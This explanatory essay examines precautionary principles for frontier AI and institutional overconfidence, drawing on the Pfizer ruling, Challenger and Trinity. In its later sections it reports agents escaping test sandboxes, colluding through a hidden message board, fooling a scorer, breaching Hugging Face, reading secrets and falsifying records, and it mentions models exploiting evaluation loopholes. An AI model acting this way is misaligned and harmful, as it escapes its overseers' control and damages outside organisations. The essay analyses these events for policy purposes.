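# Precautionary rules for developing powerful AI when institutions overrate their own safety

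## What precautionary principles say and why they are invoked for AI

A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for protective action against a serious threat before scientists have established the harm. Governments first wrote such rules for air and sea pollution, and later extended them to food, chemicals and medicines. Lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers now disagree about whether such a rule should govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in biology.

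A company about to train or deploy a model more capable than any before it must decide whether to go ahead, and any government with power over the company must decide whether to let it. Some well-informed people think the model could help a small group kill a great many others, or could act against its makers in ways they cannot reverse. Others, equally well informed, think these fears are far-fetched. The company's tests have not settled the question, so both the company and the government must decide without knowing who is right.

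### How developers build and use frontier models

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text and other data, from which it gradually learns patterns. In post-training, they refine the model for particular tasks and let it use more computing power on each answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. A safety check at the end of pre-training would therefore miss part of what the finished model can do.

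Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including to build later models. It begins before the public has access and can continue afterward. Release gives outsiders access, either through a service the company can switch off or as a publicly downloadable file that cannot be recalled. A precautionary rule that applies only at release does not cover training or internal deployment, where some of the feared harms could start.

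Those harms are of two kinds. Misuse, in which a person uses a model to do damage, is already documented. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' security analyses of malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That decision was precautionary because the companies acted without proof that a novice would succeed.

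Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) distinguish the alignment problem, which is how to get a system to pursue the goals people intend, from the control problem, which is how to switch it off or correct it when it does something else. If people solve only the control problem, the system may misbehave but they can catch and repair it, while if they solve only the alignment problem, they lose authority over a system that still serves them. If they solve neither, they have a harmful system they cannot stop, and Druzin and colleagues think humanity may get only one attempt.

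Advocates of precaution argue that people may not be able to shut down a dangerous AI system safely. A system with almost any objective would have a reason to avoid being shut down, and it might copy itself across the internet. They also argue that a society could come to depend on a system so heavily for its power grids and finance that switching it off would itself be a disaster. This last possibility is the easiest to imagine because it doesn't require the system to be cunning.

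At the extreme, loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. There are no past cases to count, so the argument for taking it seriously rests on reasoning, smaller failures and expert opinion. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey measures opinion, not the hazard itself. Druzin and colleagues also concede that most experts who warn of such an outcome do not call it likely. These experts consider its probability unclear and decline to ignore it for that reason.

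The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out three terms that decision theorists use for how much a decision-maker knows. Under "risk", a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and attach probabilities to them. Under "uncertainty", they can list the outcomes but can't attach meaningful probabilities, and under "ignorance", even their list is incomplete. Standard methods of weighing expected costs against expected benefits work well under risk. Decisions about a new frontier model are made under uncertainty at best, which is one reason people invoke precaution.

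The other reason is historical. Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Advocates of precaution conclude from such cases that a lack of proof has been a poor reason for doing nothing.

### The parts of a precautionary rule

There are many precautionary principles, and their advocates and critics often talk past each other because they have different ones in mind. The philosopher Neil Manson made them easier to compare in 2002 by identifying three parts that every version shares. The harm condition specifies what sort of damage counts. The evidence condition sets how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the damage. The third part is the response the rule prescribes if both conditions hold. Per Sandin, another philosopher,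 had drawn attention in 1999 to a further element, the force of the command, meaning whether a rule permits, recommends or requires the response.

A rule for AI developers with all these parts might read: "If a model could give substantial help towards a weapon of mass killing, and testing has not ruled this out, then the developer must hold the model back until it has added safeguards." Small changes in wording produce very different rules. If "testing has not ruled this out" became "testing has shown this", the rule would no longer be precautionary, because the developer would have to act only once the harm was established. Changing "must" to "may" would leave the developer free to release the model without safeguards. Removing "of mass killing" would extend the rule to models that could help with any weapon, and so to many more developers.

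### From the Vorsorgeprinzip to Wingspread

The English phrase "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. In the 1970s, when forests were declining and seas were polluted, West German lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive. Suspicion was enough to meet the evidence condition for these legal restrictions.

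The UN General Assembly took up the idea in 1982, when it adopted the World Charter for Nature. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the version lawyers quote most, came out of the UN's conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. A stricter version followed in 1998, written at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin by about 35 North Americans and Europeans, including lawyers, scientists and environmental campaigners. They did not represent any government, so their statement has influence but no legal force. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gave officials guidance on applying the idea.

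| Text | Harm condition | Evidence condition | Response | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects, of whatever size | Nobody fully understands the effects | The activity does not go ahead | Prohibition |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | "serious or irreversible damage" | Anything short of full certainty; no lower limit given | "cost-effective measures" | Rules out one excuse for delay |
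| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links remain unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent | Measures "should be taken" |
| European Commission (2000) | Effects that may breach the EU's chosen level of protection | A scientific evaluation leaves the risk uncertain | Anything from research to a ban | Authorities decide whether to act |

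Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing" protective measures. This wording is mandatory, but it only forbids governments from giving incomplete science as their reason for delay. A government still complies if it declines to act because the measure costs too much or because it judges the threat to be minor. Principle 15 also does not specify how much evidence is needed in the first place.

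The Wingspread statement drops most of these qualifications, including the words "serious or irreversible" and the requirement that measures be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, who must supply the evidence and loses the decision if the evidence falls short. The decision process must be open and democratic, include the people whom the activity may affect, and consider every alternative, including not going ahead.

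Precautionary principles are usually divided into weak and strong forms. Rio is the standard example of the weak form, which holds that a lack of proof does not justify inaction. Wingspread is the standard example of the strong form, in which an uncertain threat is itself a reason to act, usually with the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. The World Charter's flat prohibition is stronger still.

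Under a weak rule, the company with the inconclusive tests could not skip a safeguard merely because nobody had proved the model dangerous, but it could skip one whose burden outweighed its benefit. A strong rule like Wingspread's would require it to take protective measures and to produce evidence that the model was safe enough. Under the World Charter's wording, it could not train the model at all, since nobody fully understands what a new frontier model can do.

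The weak form is so mild that hardly anyone rejects it and it settles few disputes. The strong form would settle many more, and it receives nearly all the criticism, including the charge that it is incoherent because it forbids every option, even precaution.

### The European Commission's conditions

The Commission, the EU's executive body, tried to make the principle usable without letting governments use it to disguise trade protection. It first distinguishes prudence in assessing risk from precaution in deciding how to act on it, a distinction that people who argue about AI often miss. Scientists are prudent when they build caution into their estimates. For example, they may set the acceptable daily intake of a chemical well below the level the data suggest, to allow for differences between species and between individuals. Precaution applies at the later stage of deciding what to do, when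 the science cannot settle how large the risk is. An AI company that adds a safety margin to its test scores is being prudent in this sense, but it still has to make the precautionary decision.

Before officials may invoke the principle, they must identify a potentially harmful effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. The evaluation must leave the risk too uncertain to determine. Even then, the principle does not require any particular response. The Commission treats how much risk a society should accept as a political question. Officials may do nothing, fund research, warn the public, issue recommendations or impose binding limits. They should take account of a minority scientific view if its holders are credible.

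If officials do act, several conditions apply:

- **Proportionality.** The measure should fit the level of protection that society has chosen, and it should not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well. A total ban will sometimes be excessive and sometimes be the only adequate response.
- **Consistency.** The measure should resemble, in scope and kind, those already in force in equivalent areas where the science is complete. Like cases also call for like treatment.
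- **Costs and benefits.** Officials should compare acting with not acting, over the short and the long term. The comparison is wider than an economic one, and the protection of health weighs more than money.
- **Review.** The measure lasts as long as the science stays inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Officials must revisit it as findings come in, and research must continue in the meantime.

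Consistency would be awkward to apply to AI because the result depends heavily on what AI is compared with. Almost any restriction on a model looks extreme compared with the rules for other software, but most look lax compared with the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

Under the Commission's approach to review, how long a measure lasts depends on the growth of knowledge rather than on a fixed date. A halt to AI training with no research programme attached would fail this condition, since nothing would be happening that could justify lifting it. The Commission's reasoning about delayed harm also suits AI fairly well. Where effects will appear only ten or twenty years later, people can reduce them only at the time of exposure, so a measure may be proportionate even though nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

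The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment. In practice, it also covers consumer policy, food, and human, animal and plant health, according to the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, *The precautionary principle*.

### How little evidence is too little: the Pfizer case

Two years after the Communication, the EU's Court of First Instance ruled in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99) on a measure that rested on thin evidence. Segnana (2002) describes the case in *The Precautionary Principle*. Farmers fed animals an antibiotic called virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Danish authorities feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and that the resistance would pass to people, making a related family of drugs, the streptogramins, ineffective. But Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, and the Danish veterinary laboratory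 that raised the alarm conceded that there was no acute threat to public health.

In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban on virginiamycin. Denmark submitted a further study, on live rats, and the committee said it added nothing new. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still withdrew the authorisations for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

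The Court upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that authorities need no conclusive evidence that a risk is real, and need not wait for the harm to appear. But a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", that is, on conjecture without scientific support. Authorities must first obtain as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allow, from independent experts who work in the open. They may then depart from the experts' advice, but only for reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Council had three studies that supported the link between animal feed and resistance in humans, and the Court gave weight to the fact that resistance is close to irreversible once it spreads. The judges asked only whether the institutions had made a manifest error. As Segnana stresses, they did not decide which scientists were right.

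The judgment concerns farm antibiotics under EU law and does not bind AI regulators outside the EU, but its reasoning also applies to AI. Under that reasoning, a developer could not defeat a precautionary rule by pointing out that no model has yet caused a mass-casualty attack, though a regulator would need more than speculation about a future machine's goals to justify the rule.

Biological misuse seems to meet the Court's standard easily, because the concern comes from tests on actual models. It is less clear whether permanent loss of control does. Druzin and colleagues put it among the threats whose existence scientists dispute, and they illustrate it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. On its own, the thought experiment is the sort of thing the Court meant by conjecture. Observations of real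 models come closer to what the Court wanted. For example, Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### Does international law already require states to act?

Druzin and colleagues make a bolder claim than any of these texts. They argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, so no new treaty is needed to create that duty.

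They start from the premise that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law that covers public health and dangerous technology as well as the environment. The principle applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and they take the alarm of many leading AI experts to show that AI poses such a threat. On their reading, the principle requires states to act against the threat rather than merely permitting them to, and scientific disagreement does not justify delay. They also rely on human rights law, under which the right to life can oblige a state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

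Respectable legal authority supports the claim that precaution can be obligatory. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to the duty of due diligence that states owe when they sponsor seabed mining. It held that the duty applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v Romania* (2009) the European Court of Human Rights drew on the Rio principle when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to evaluate an industrial hazard seriously and to inform the public. The paper also quotes a negotiator for the small island states, who told the 1991 climate talks "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in response to calls to wait for conclusive evidence.

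The weakest step in the argument is extending the principle from the environment to AI. Druzin and colleagues list the authorities against it in their own footnotes. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle is confined to the environment. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". The Commission declared in 2000 that it had become a full-fledged general principle of international law, but the Commission had trade positions to defend. In 2006 a WTO panel could find no authoritative decision by an international court or tribunal recognizing it as one. The two rulings in the previous paragraph concern seabed mining and industrial pollution, and most courts would probably be reluctant to extend them to software.

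Even if a court took the step, the resulting duty would require little. A duty of diligence requires a state to assess the danger, inform people, cooperate with other states and take "appropriate" measures. A government could reasonably argue that it had done all this by passing a reporting law and setting up a research institute. The duty does not specify when a company must stop training a model. The argument is a good reason for states to negotiate a rule, but a much weaker reason to think that one already exists.

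### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a timing problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations and does not say which mistake is worse.

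A law passed too early can become less effective as AI development changes. Suppose a law requires safeguards for models based on the computing power used in their pre-training. As more of the gains in capability come from post-training, the law would cover fewer and fewer of the models lawmakers were worried about, and companies would still be paying to comply with it.

The case for waiting assumes that the evidence will improve, which may not happen with AI. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, partly because models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. Dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until a model is in use. Waiting another year would provide more data about older models, but tests of new models might become less reliable in the meantime.

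Precautionary principles relieve only part of this difficulty. The weak form rules out one bad reason for waiting but does not address the risk of wasted effort. The Commission's review condition does address that risk, provided that officials revise their measures when the findings change, which governments do not reliably do. The two mistakes also differ in whether they can be undone, since a legislature can repeal a bad rule, though not without some loss, while extinction is permanent. This favours early action against the gravest harms, but how strongly depends on the probability of those harms, which nobody can measure.

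Someone must judge whether a threat is serious enough to act on. As of February 2026, most AI risk management was still voluntary, and twelve companies had published or updated their own safety frameworks during the previous year. The company that wants to go ahead therefore usually makes that judgment first, and organisations in that position tend to overrate their own safety.

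## How institutions come to overrate their own safety

A company can overestimate or underestimate the safety of its own model. If its errors were random, outsiders would have no reason to adjust its estimates up or down. Institutional overconfidence is an organisation's systematic tendency to be more confident in its safety, competence or estimates than its evidence supports. This can happen without anyone lying. An organisation can be overconfident even when most of its staff are not, if those with doubts don't make the decisions.

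A company that has an accident was overconfident if, beforehand, it was more confident in its safety than its evidence at the time justified. The accident alone does not show this, because even a company that correctly puts the chance of an accident at 1 percent will occasionally have one.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence." A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. The third error, overprecision, is being too certain that one's answer is accurate. Researchers measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. The ranges people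 give contain the correct figure less than half the time.

All three errors can occur in an AI company. Its security team overestimates its safeguards if it trusts a test environment to contain a model that can escape. An overprecise team might put the chance of escape between 1 and 2 percent, even though its tests cover only the weaknesses its engineers already know about.

Overplacement is the belief that one's own company is more careful than its rivals and so ought to reach the most powerful systems first. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes how such beliefs shaped the industry. He recounts that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI, but these companies cannot all be the most trustworthy.

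The errors do not always go together. On hard tasks, such as riding a unicycle, people tend to overestimate how well they do and yet rank themselves below others. On easy tasks they underestimate their performance but think they have beaten everyone else. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming any vanity. Before a quiz, a person has some expectation of her score. Afterwards she has a rough impression of how it went, and a sensible estimate combines the two:

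estimate = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × impression

α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10 but scored 2 because the quiz was unexpectedly hard. If her impression is accurate and α is 0.4, she estimates her score as 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. She knows even less about how the others did, so she relies more on her prior expectation for them. With α at 0.7, she estimates that they scored 4.1. She therefore overestimates her own score but still thinks she did worse than the others.

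Containing a new frontier model is hard, and a company's expectations come partly from older models that were easier to contain. Honest staff who reason well could therefore overrate their safeguards until they have enough experience with the new model. The theory less easily explains the industry's overplacement, because it predicts that people facing a hard problem will think others are handling it better. The experiments also tested individuals, mostly on quiz questions, and organisations can misjudge their safety in other ways.

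### Incentives and self-selection

People who halt work face immediate consequences, such as a late launch, idle computers or a disappointed manager. If they carry on, usually nothing bad happens. When a warning is ambiguous, the easiest interpretation to accept is the one that lets work continue, and people can come to believe it sincerely.

A similar calculation applies to an employee who thinks disaster is likely. The company would carry on without him if he resigned, and by staying he earns a great deal and works with people he admires. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, presents this reasoning as unlikely to explain most of the behaviour at AI companies and gives more weight to self-selection. Someone who thinks a problem is manageable is more likely to start a company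 to solve it. Even if researchers' estimates of the danger were right on average, the founders would tend to be among the more optimistic, and they would hire people willing to join them.

Departures can strengthen the effect. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a reckless race. Each resignation like this removes a worried person from the company's internal debates. But the selection is far from complete. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and wrote that he believed the company was trying its best.

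### Challenger

NASA's management of the space shuttle shows how an organisation can persuade itself over several years that it is safe. The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its solid-fuel boosters and let hot gas escape.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986), compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. It eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68, which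 is close to the engineers' estimate.

The engineers' doubts did not spread up the hierarchy. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300 for the main engines alone, while the managers they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000. Managers also dismissed the record of earlier rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel flights had failed. They argued that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

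Management also relied on the shuttle's own record of 24 missions without a loss before Challenger's last flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as management claimed, a clean record was almost certain. Since the record was likely either way, it was only slight evidence for management's figure.

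Those flights had not gone as designed either. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier missions, although the engineers had designed them not to erode at all. In one case the gas had eroded a third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut as deep as a full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

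NASA also loosened its rules as problems appeared. It had originally approved engine parts for a given running time only after two samples had run twice that long without failing. When inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, officials set the limit at the shortest running time known to have produced a crack. They then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

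In her 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called the normalization of deviance. Something departs from the rules or the design, nothing terrible happens, and people treat the departure as normal when they make the next decision. In her account, most of the people involved thought they were following proper procedure.

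Challenger is a clear case of unjustified confidence, but some doubt remains about what management believed. Feynman wrote that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption", so the estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure may have been partly salesmanship. He was more definite about the seals, where he thought the officials had fooled themselves.

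AI developers have even less reason than NASA to rely on past successes. A shuttle is much the same machine from one flight to the next, but developers build each new model to do things the last one could not. Failures may also take time to appear. Häggström points out that people kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for months after release.

### The Trinity report

Before the first nuclear test, codenamed Trinity, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely. Three of them analysed the risk using assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger, and still concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. They ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

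Häggström presents this as a precedent for AI companies that put everyone at risk. His account suggests that the project's leaders had the report before the test, but the report is from 1946 and the test took place in July 1945. In the report, the physicists still expressed doubts a year after the first explosion, but work on larger bombs continued.

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, and they handled the evidence much better than NASA did. They made pessimistic assumptions and wrote down what they did not know, so it is hard to call them overconfident. But their doubts had no effect on the work, because nobody had decided how much doubt would be enough to stop it.

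Häggström finds the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, said that the risks needed further research, and released it. The parallel is a little unfair, since scientists end papers on almost any subject by asking for more research. Still, outsiders can infer little about how a company will act from its admission of uncertainty.

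### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models worked as agents, carrying out long sequences of actions without a person directing each step. Agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, helped each other cheat on their tasks through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the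 automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI published its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives further details of OpenAI's technical report. The left-hand column below lists the judgments that OpenAI stated or its actions implied.

| What OpenAI relied on | What happened |
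|---|---|
| Staff had tested and validated the isolated test environment | Agents got out by combining weaknesses that nobody had known about |
| On June 27, on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and judged that the test could continue | Agents used a rebuilt board to coordinate the July attack |
| After an outage in early July, staff made repairs and resumed testing | By July 8, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board |
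| OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests | OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach |

The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

Some of this looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Security staff receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI's account does not give the number of similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed. A company cannot test an environment against undiscovered weaknesses, but it can know that they probably exist, especially when it is testing whether its models can find them. Relying on one barrier in those circumstances suggests overprecision.

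OpenAI had less excuse for leaving out monitors, which it already used for most of its employees' work with coding agents and for many large training runs. The unmonitored tests asked models to break into software after OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The tests also lacked protections that its customers' models have. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company had effective safeguards and seems to have thought the test environment made them unnecessary.

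OpenAI also failed to pass on what its staff knew. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the board existed or what it meant, so they could be sincerely confident in their repairs even though the company already had evidence that cast doubt on those repairs. As at NASA, not everyone in the institution shared its confidence.

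Most of the evidence about what OpenAI believed comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators studied only July 7 to 13, and their agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of the company's own inquiry. They took no payment from OpenAI and could read the agents' unedited reasoning, so their account of what the agents did deserves considerable trust. But they did not examine why staff failed to act on the signs in May and June.

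People also disagreed about how dangerous OpenAI should have considered the models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's risk policy. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question directly and said it was conducting a review. The exchange does not establish that OpenAI had misclassified the models, but it shows how much a model's rating depends on who applies the definition.

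### Other developers, and the dispute over Preparedness

Axios reports that, in the weeks after OpenAI's case, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Anthropic had assumed that its tests would affect only their intended targets, but its models breached three outside organisations.

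The problem extended to tests that outside firms ran. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended boundaries. OpenAI attributed this to the test settings and controls combined with the models' growing abilities.

These cases make it less likely that one careless team was to blame, because several organisations relied on barriers that more capable models could cross. This pattern fits the idea that developers carry over expectations from weaker models. The failure rate is unknown because the companies have not published how many comparable tests stayed within bounds.

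Weaker evidence comes from an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, the newspaper dated the change to late July, soon after the attack, and linked it to streamlining before OpenAI sold shares to the public. A spokesperson told the technology site TNW that OpenAI had not disbanded the team, and described separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

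The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior people in charge of different kinds of risk, but they disagree about whether a team still exists. This arrangement could put risk experts closer to the work they assess, or it could leave nobody with the time and standing to object to a launch. The dispute doesn't show which happened, so the reorganisation isn't proof of complacency.

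### Developers who say their work could kill everyone

Many AI developers say their work might end in catastrophe, and anyone who calls them overconfident has to explain why. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

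Some risk estimates avoid false precision by giving very wide ranges. If Anyone Builds It quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, giving a probability of extinction of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within a year of roughly human-level AI. A former head of alignment at OpenAI said more than 10 and less than 90 percent.

NASA's managers launched after claiming the risk was tiny, whereas some AI executives go ahead while saying the risk is enormous. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the executives' figures with bridge engineering, where designers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. It suggests that AI researchers have become so used to discussing extinction that the numbers no longer affect them, and that some do not believe what they say. The first suggestion resembles Vaughan's normalization, applied to a forecast instead of a worn part. The second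 comes close to guessing at private beliefs, and almost any behaviour could be made to fit it.

Developers' conduct also provides some counter-evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe developers' precautionary safeguards against biological misuse. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published an account of the signals it had missed and gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. It deserves credit for this, though Hugging Face had made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

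A simpler explanation for most of this evidence is that people can be frank about a distant catastrophe and still trust a particular safeguard too much. An engineer may think AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and also believe that this week's test environment is secure. The failures of 2026 came from too much trust in particular safeguards. They matter more for a precautionary rule than the executives' general pessimism, because the decision to run a test or release a model usually depends on whether a specific safeguard will work.

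### Overconfidence or competitive pressure?

Häggström calls ignorance of the danger an "untenable" explanation for the leading companies' behaviour, since their leaders have discussed the danger so often. He offers four other explanations: the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway, the belief that one's own company should build it first, a culture of "we can handle it", and short-term commercial rewards.

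Two of these are forms of overconfidence. A company that insists on being first probably overrates itself relative to its rivals, and one that assumes it will solve alignment in time may be overestimating its abilities. The other two would affect even a company that judged the risk perfectly. If its directors believe that a rival will build the same system regardless, they may think that stopping would lose them the market without making anyone safer.

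Governments can add to the pressure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not. Companies also help create the conditions they complain about. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology firms of calling for restraint while paying lobbyists to prevent it, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Bores is a prominent critic of the industry, but his claim about lobbying is easier to check than a claim about what people think.

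The 2026 incidents do not clearly favor either explanation, and both probably contributed. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, as one would expect if it had overrated its safeguards and then realized its mistake. But competition could explain why the safeguards were weak in the first place. Monitoring uses computing power that could go to research, and a company in a hurry has less time to investigate strange alerts. Competitive pressure also makes comforting beliefs about safety more attractive, and those beliefs make racing easier to justify.

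The right policy depends on whether a company underestimates the risk or accepts it and continues because of its rivals. Outsiders can correct an underestimate by checking the company's estimates. A higher estimate will not change the course of a company that already accepts the risk, so that company needs a rule that binds its rivals as well.

### Are regulators and critics better judges?

NASA is a government agency and the military ran the Manhattan Project, so public control doesn't guarantee good judgment. A separate regulator would have less interest in a launch, but it would have incentives of its own. Officials can expect blame for a disaster they allowed and very little for useful products they delayed, which encourages excessive caution. Political goals can push them the other way. A regulator answering to a government that shares Bessent's view of China would have reason to find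 American models safe enough. Regulators also underrated the danger of asbestos for decades, even though they weren't the ones selling it.

Critics can underrate the danger as well. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, listed five things she had been very wrong about in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, perhaps leaving occasional notes. She had not expected hundreds of them to work as a team, accept failure on their own tasks for the sake of the group, or try to falsify the records of what they had done, even though her job was to look for this kind of behaviour.

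Her next forecast may be too high. She wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, and that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Some readers thought she meant that a takeover was six months away, so she revised the post to explain. Readers can check the claim about a hidden operation by early 2027, but they can't check the "halfway" claim because there is no scale for measuring progress toward a takeover.

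Critics also select themselves, but in the opposite direction from founders, because people who think AI is likely to be fatal are more likely to join a campaign against it. Their colleagues will then tend to agree with them. If Anyone Builds It dismisses executives' figures as guesses, but its own claim that superintelligence would kill everyone leaves far less room for error than "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Moore and Healy note that people commonly overestimate rare dangers, such as being injured in a terrorist attack. If extinction from AI is also very unlikely, the public and its representatives may be overestimating that danger too.

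NASA's critics could eventually compare their estimates with the record of 135 shuttle flights. Nobody will have a record like that for human extinction, so neither AI developers nor their critics can show that their estimates of that risk are well calibrated. A regulator with good reason to distrust a company's estimate therefore has to work out how far to adjust it for possible errors in the reasoning behind it, rather than just adopt a critic's estimate.

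## Correcting a risk estimate for the chance that it is wrong

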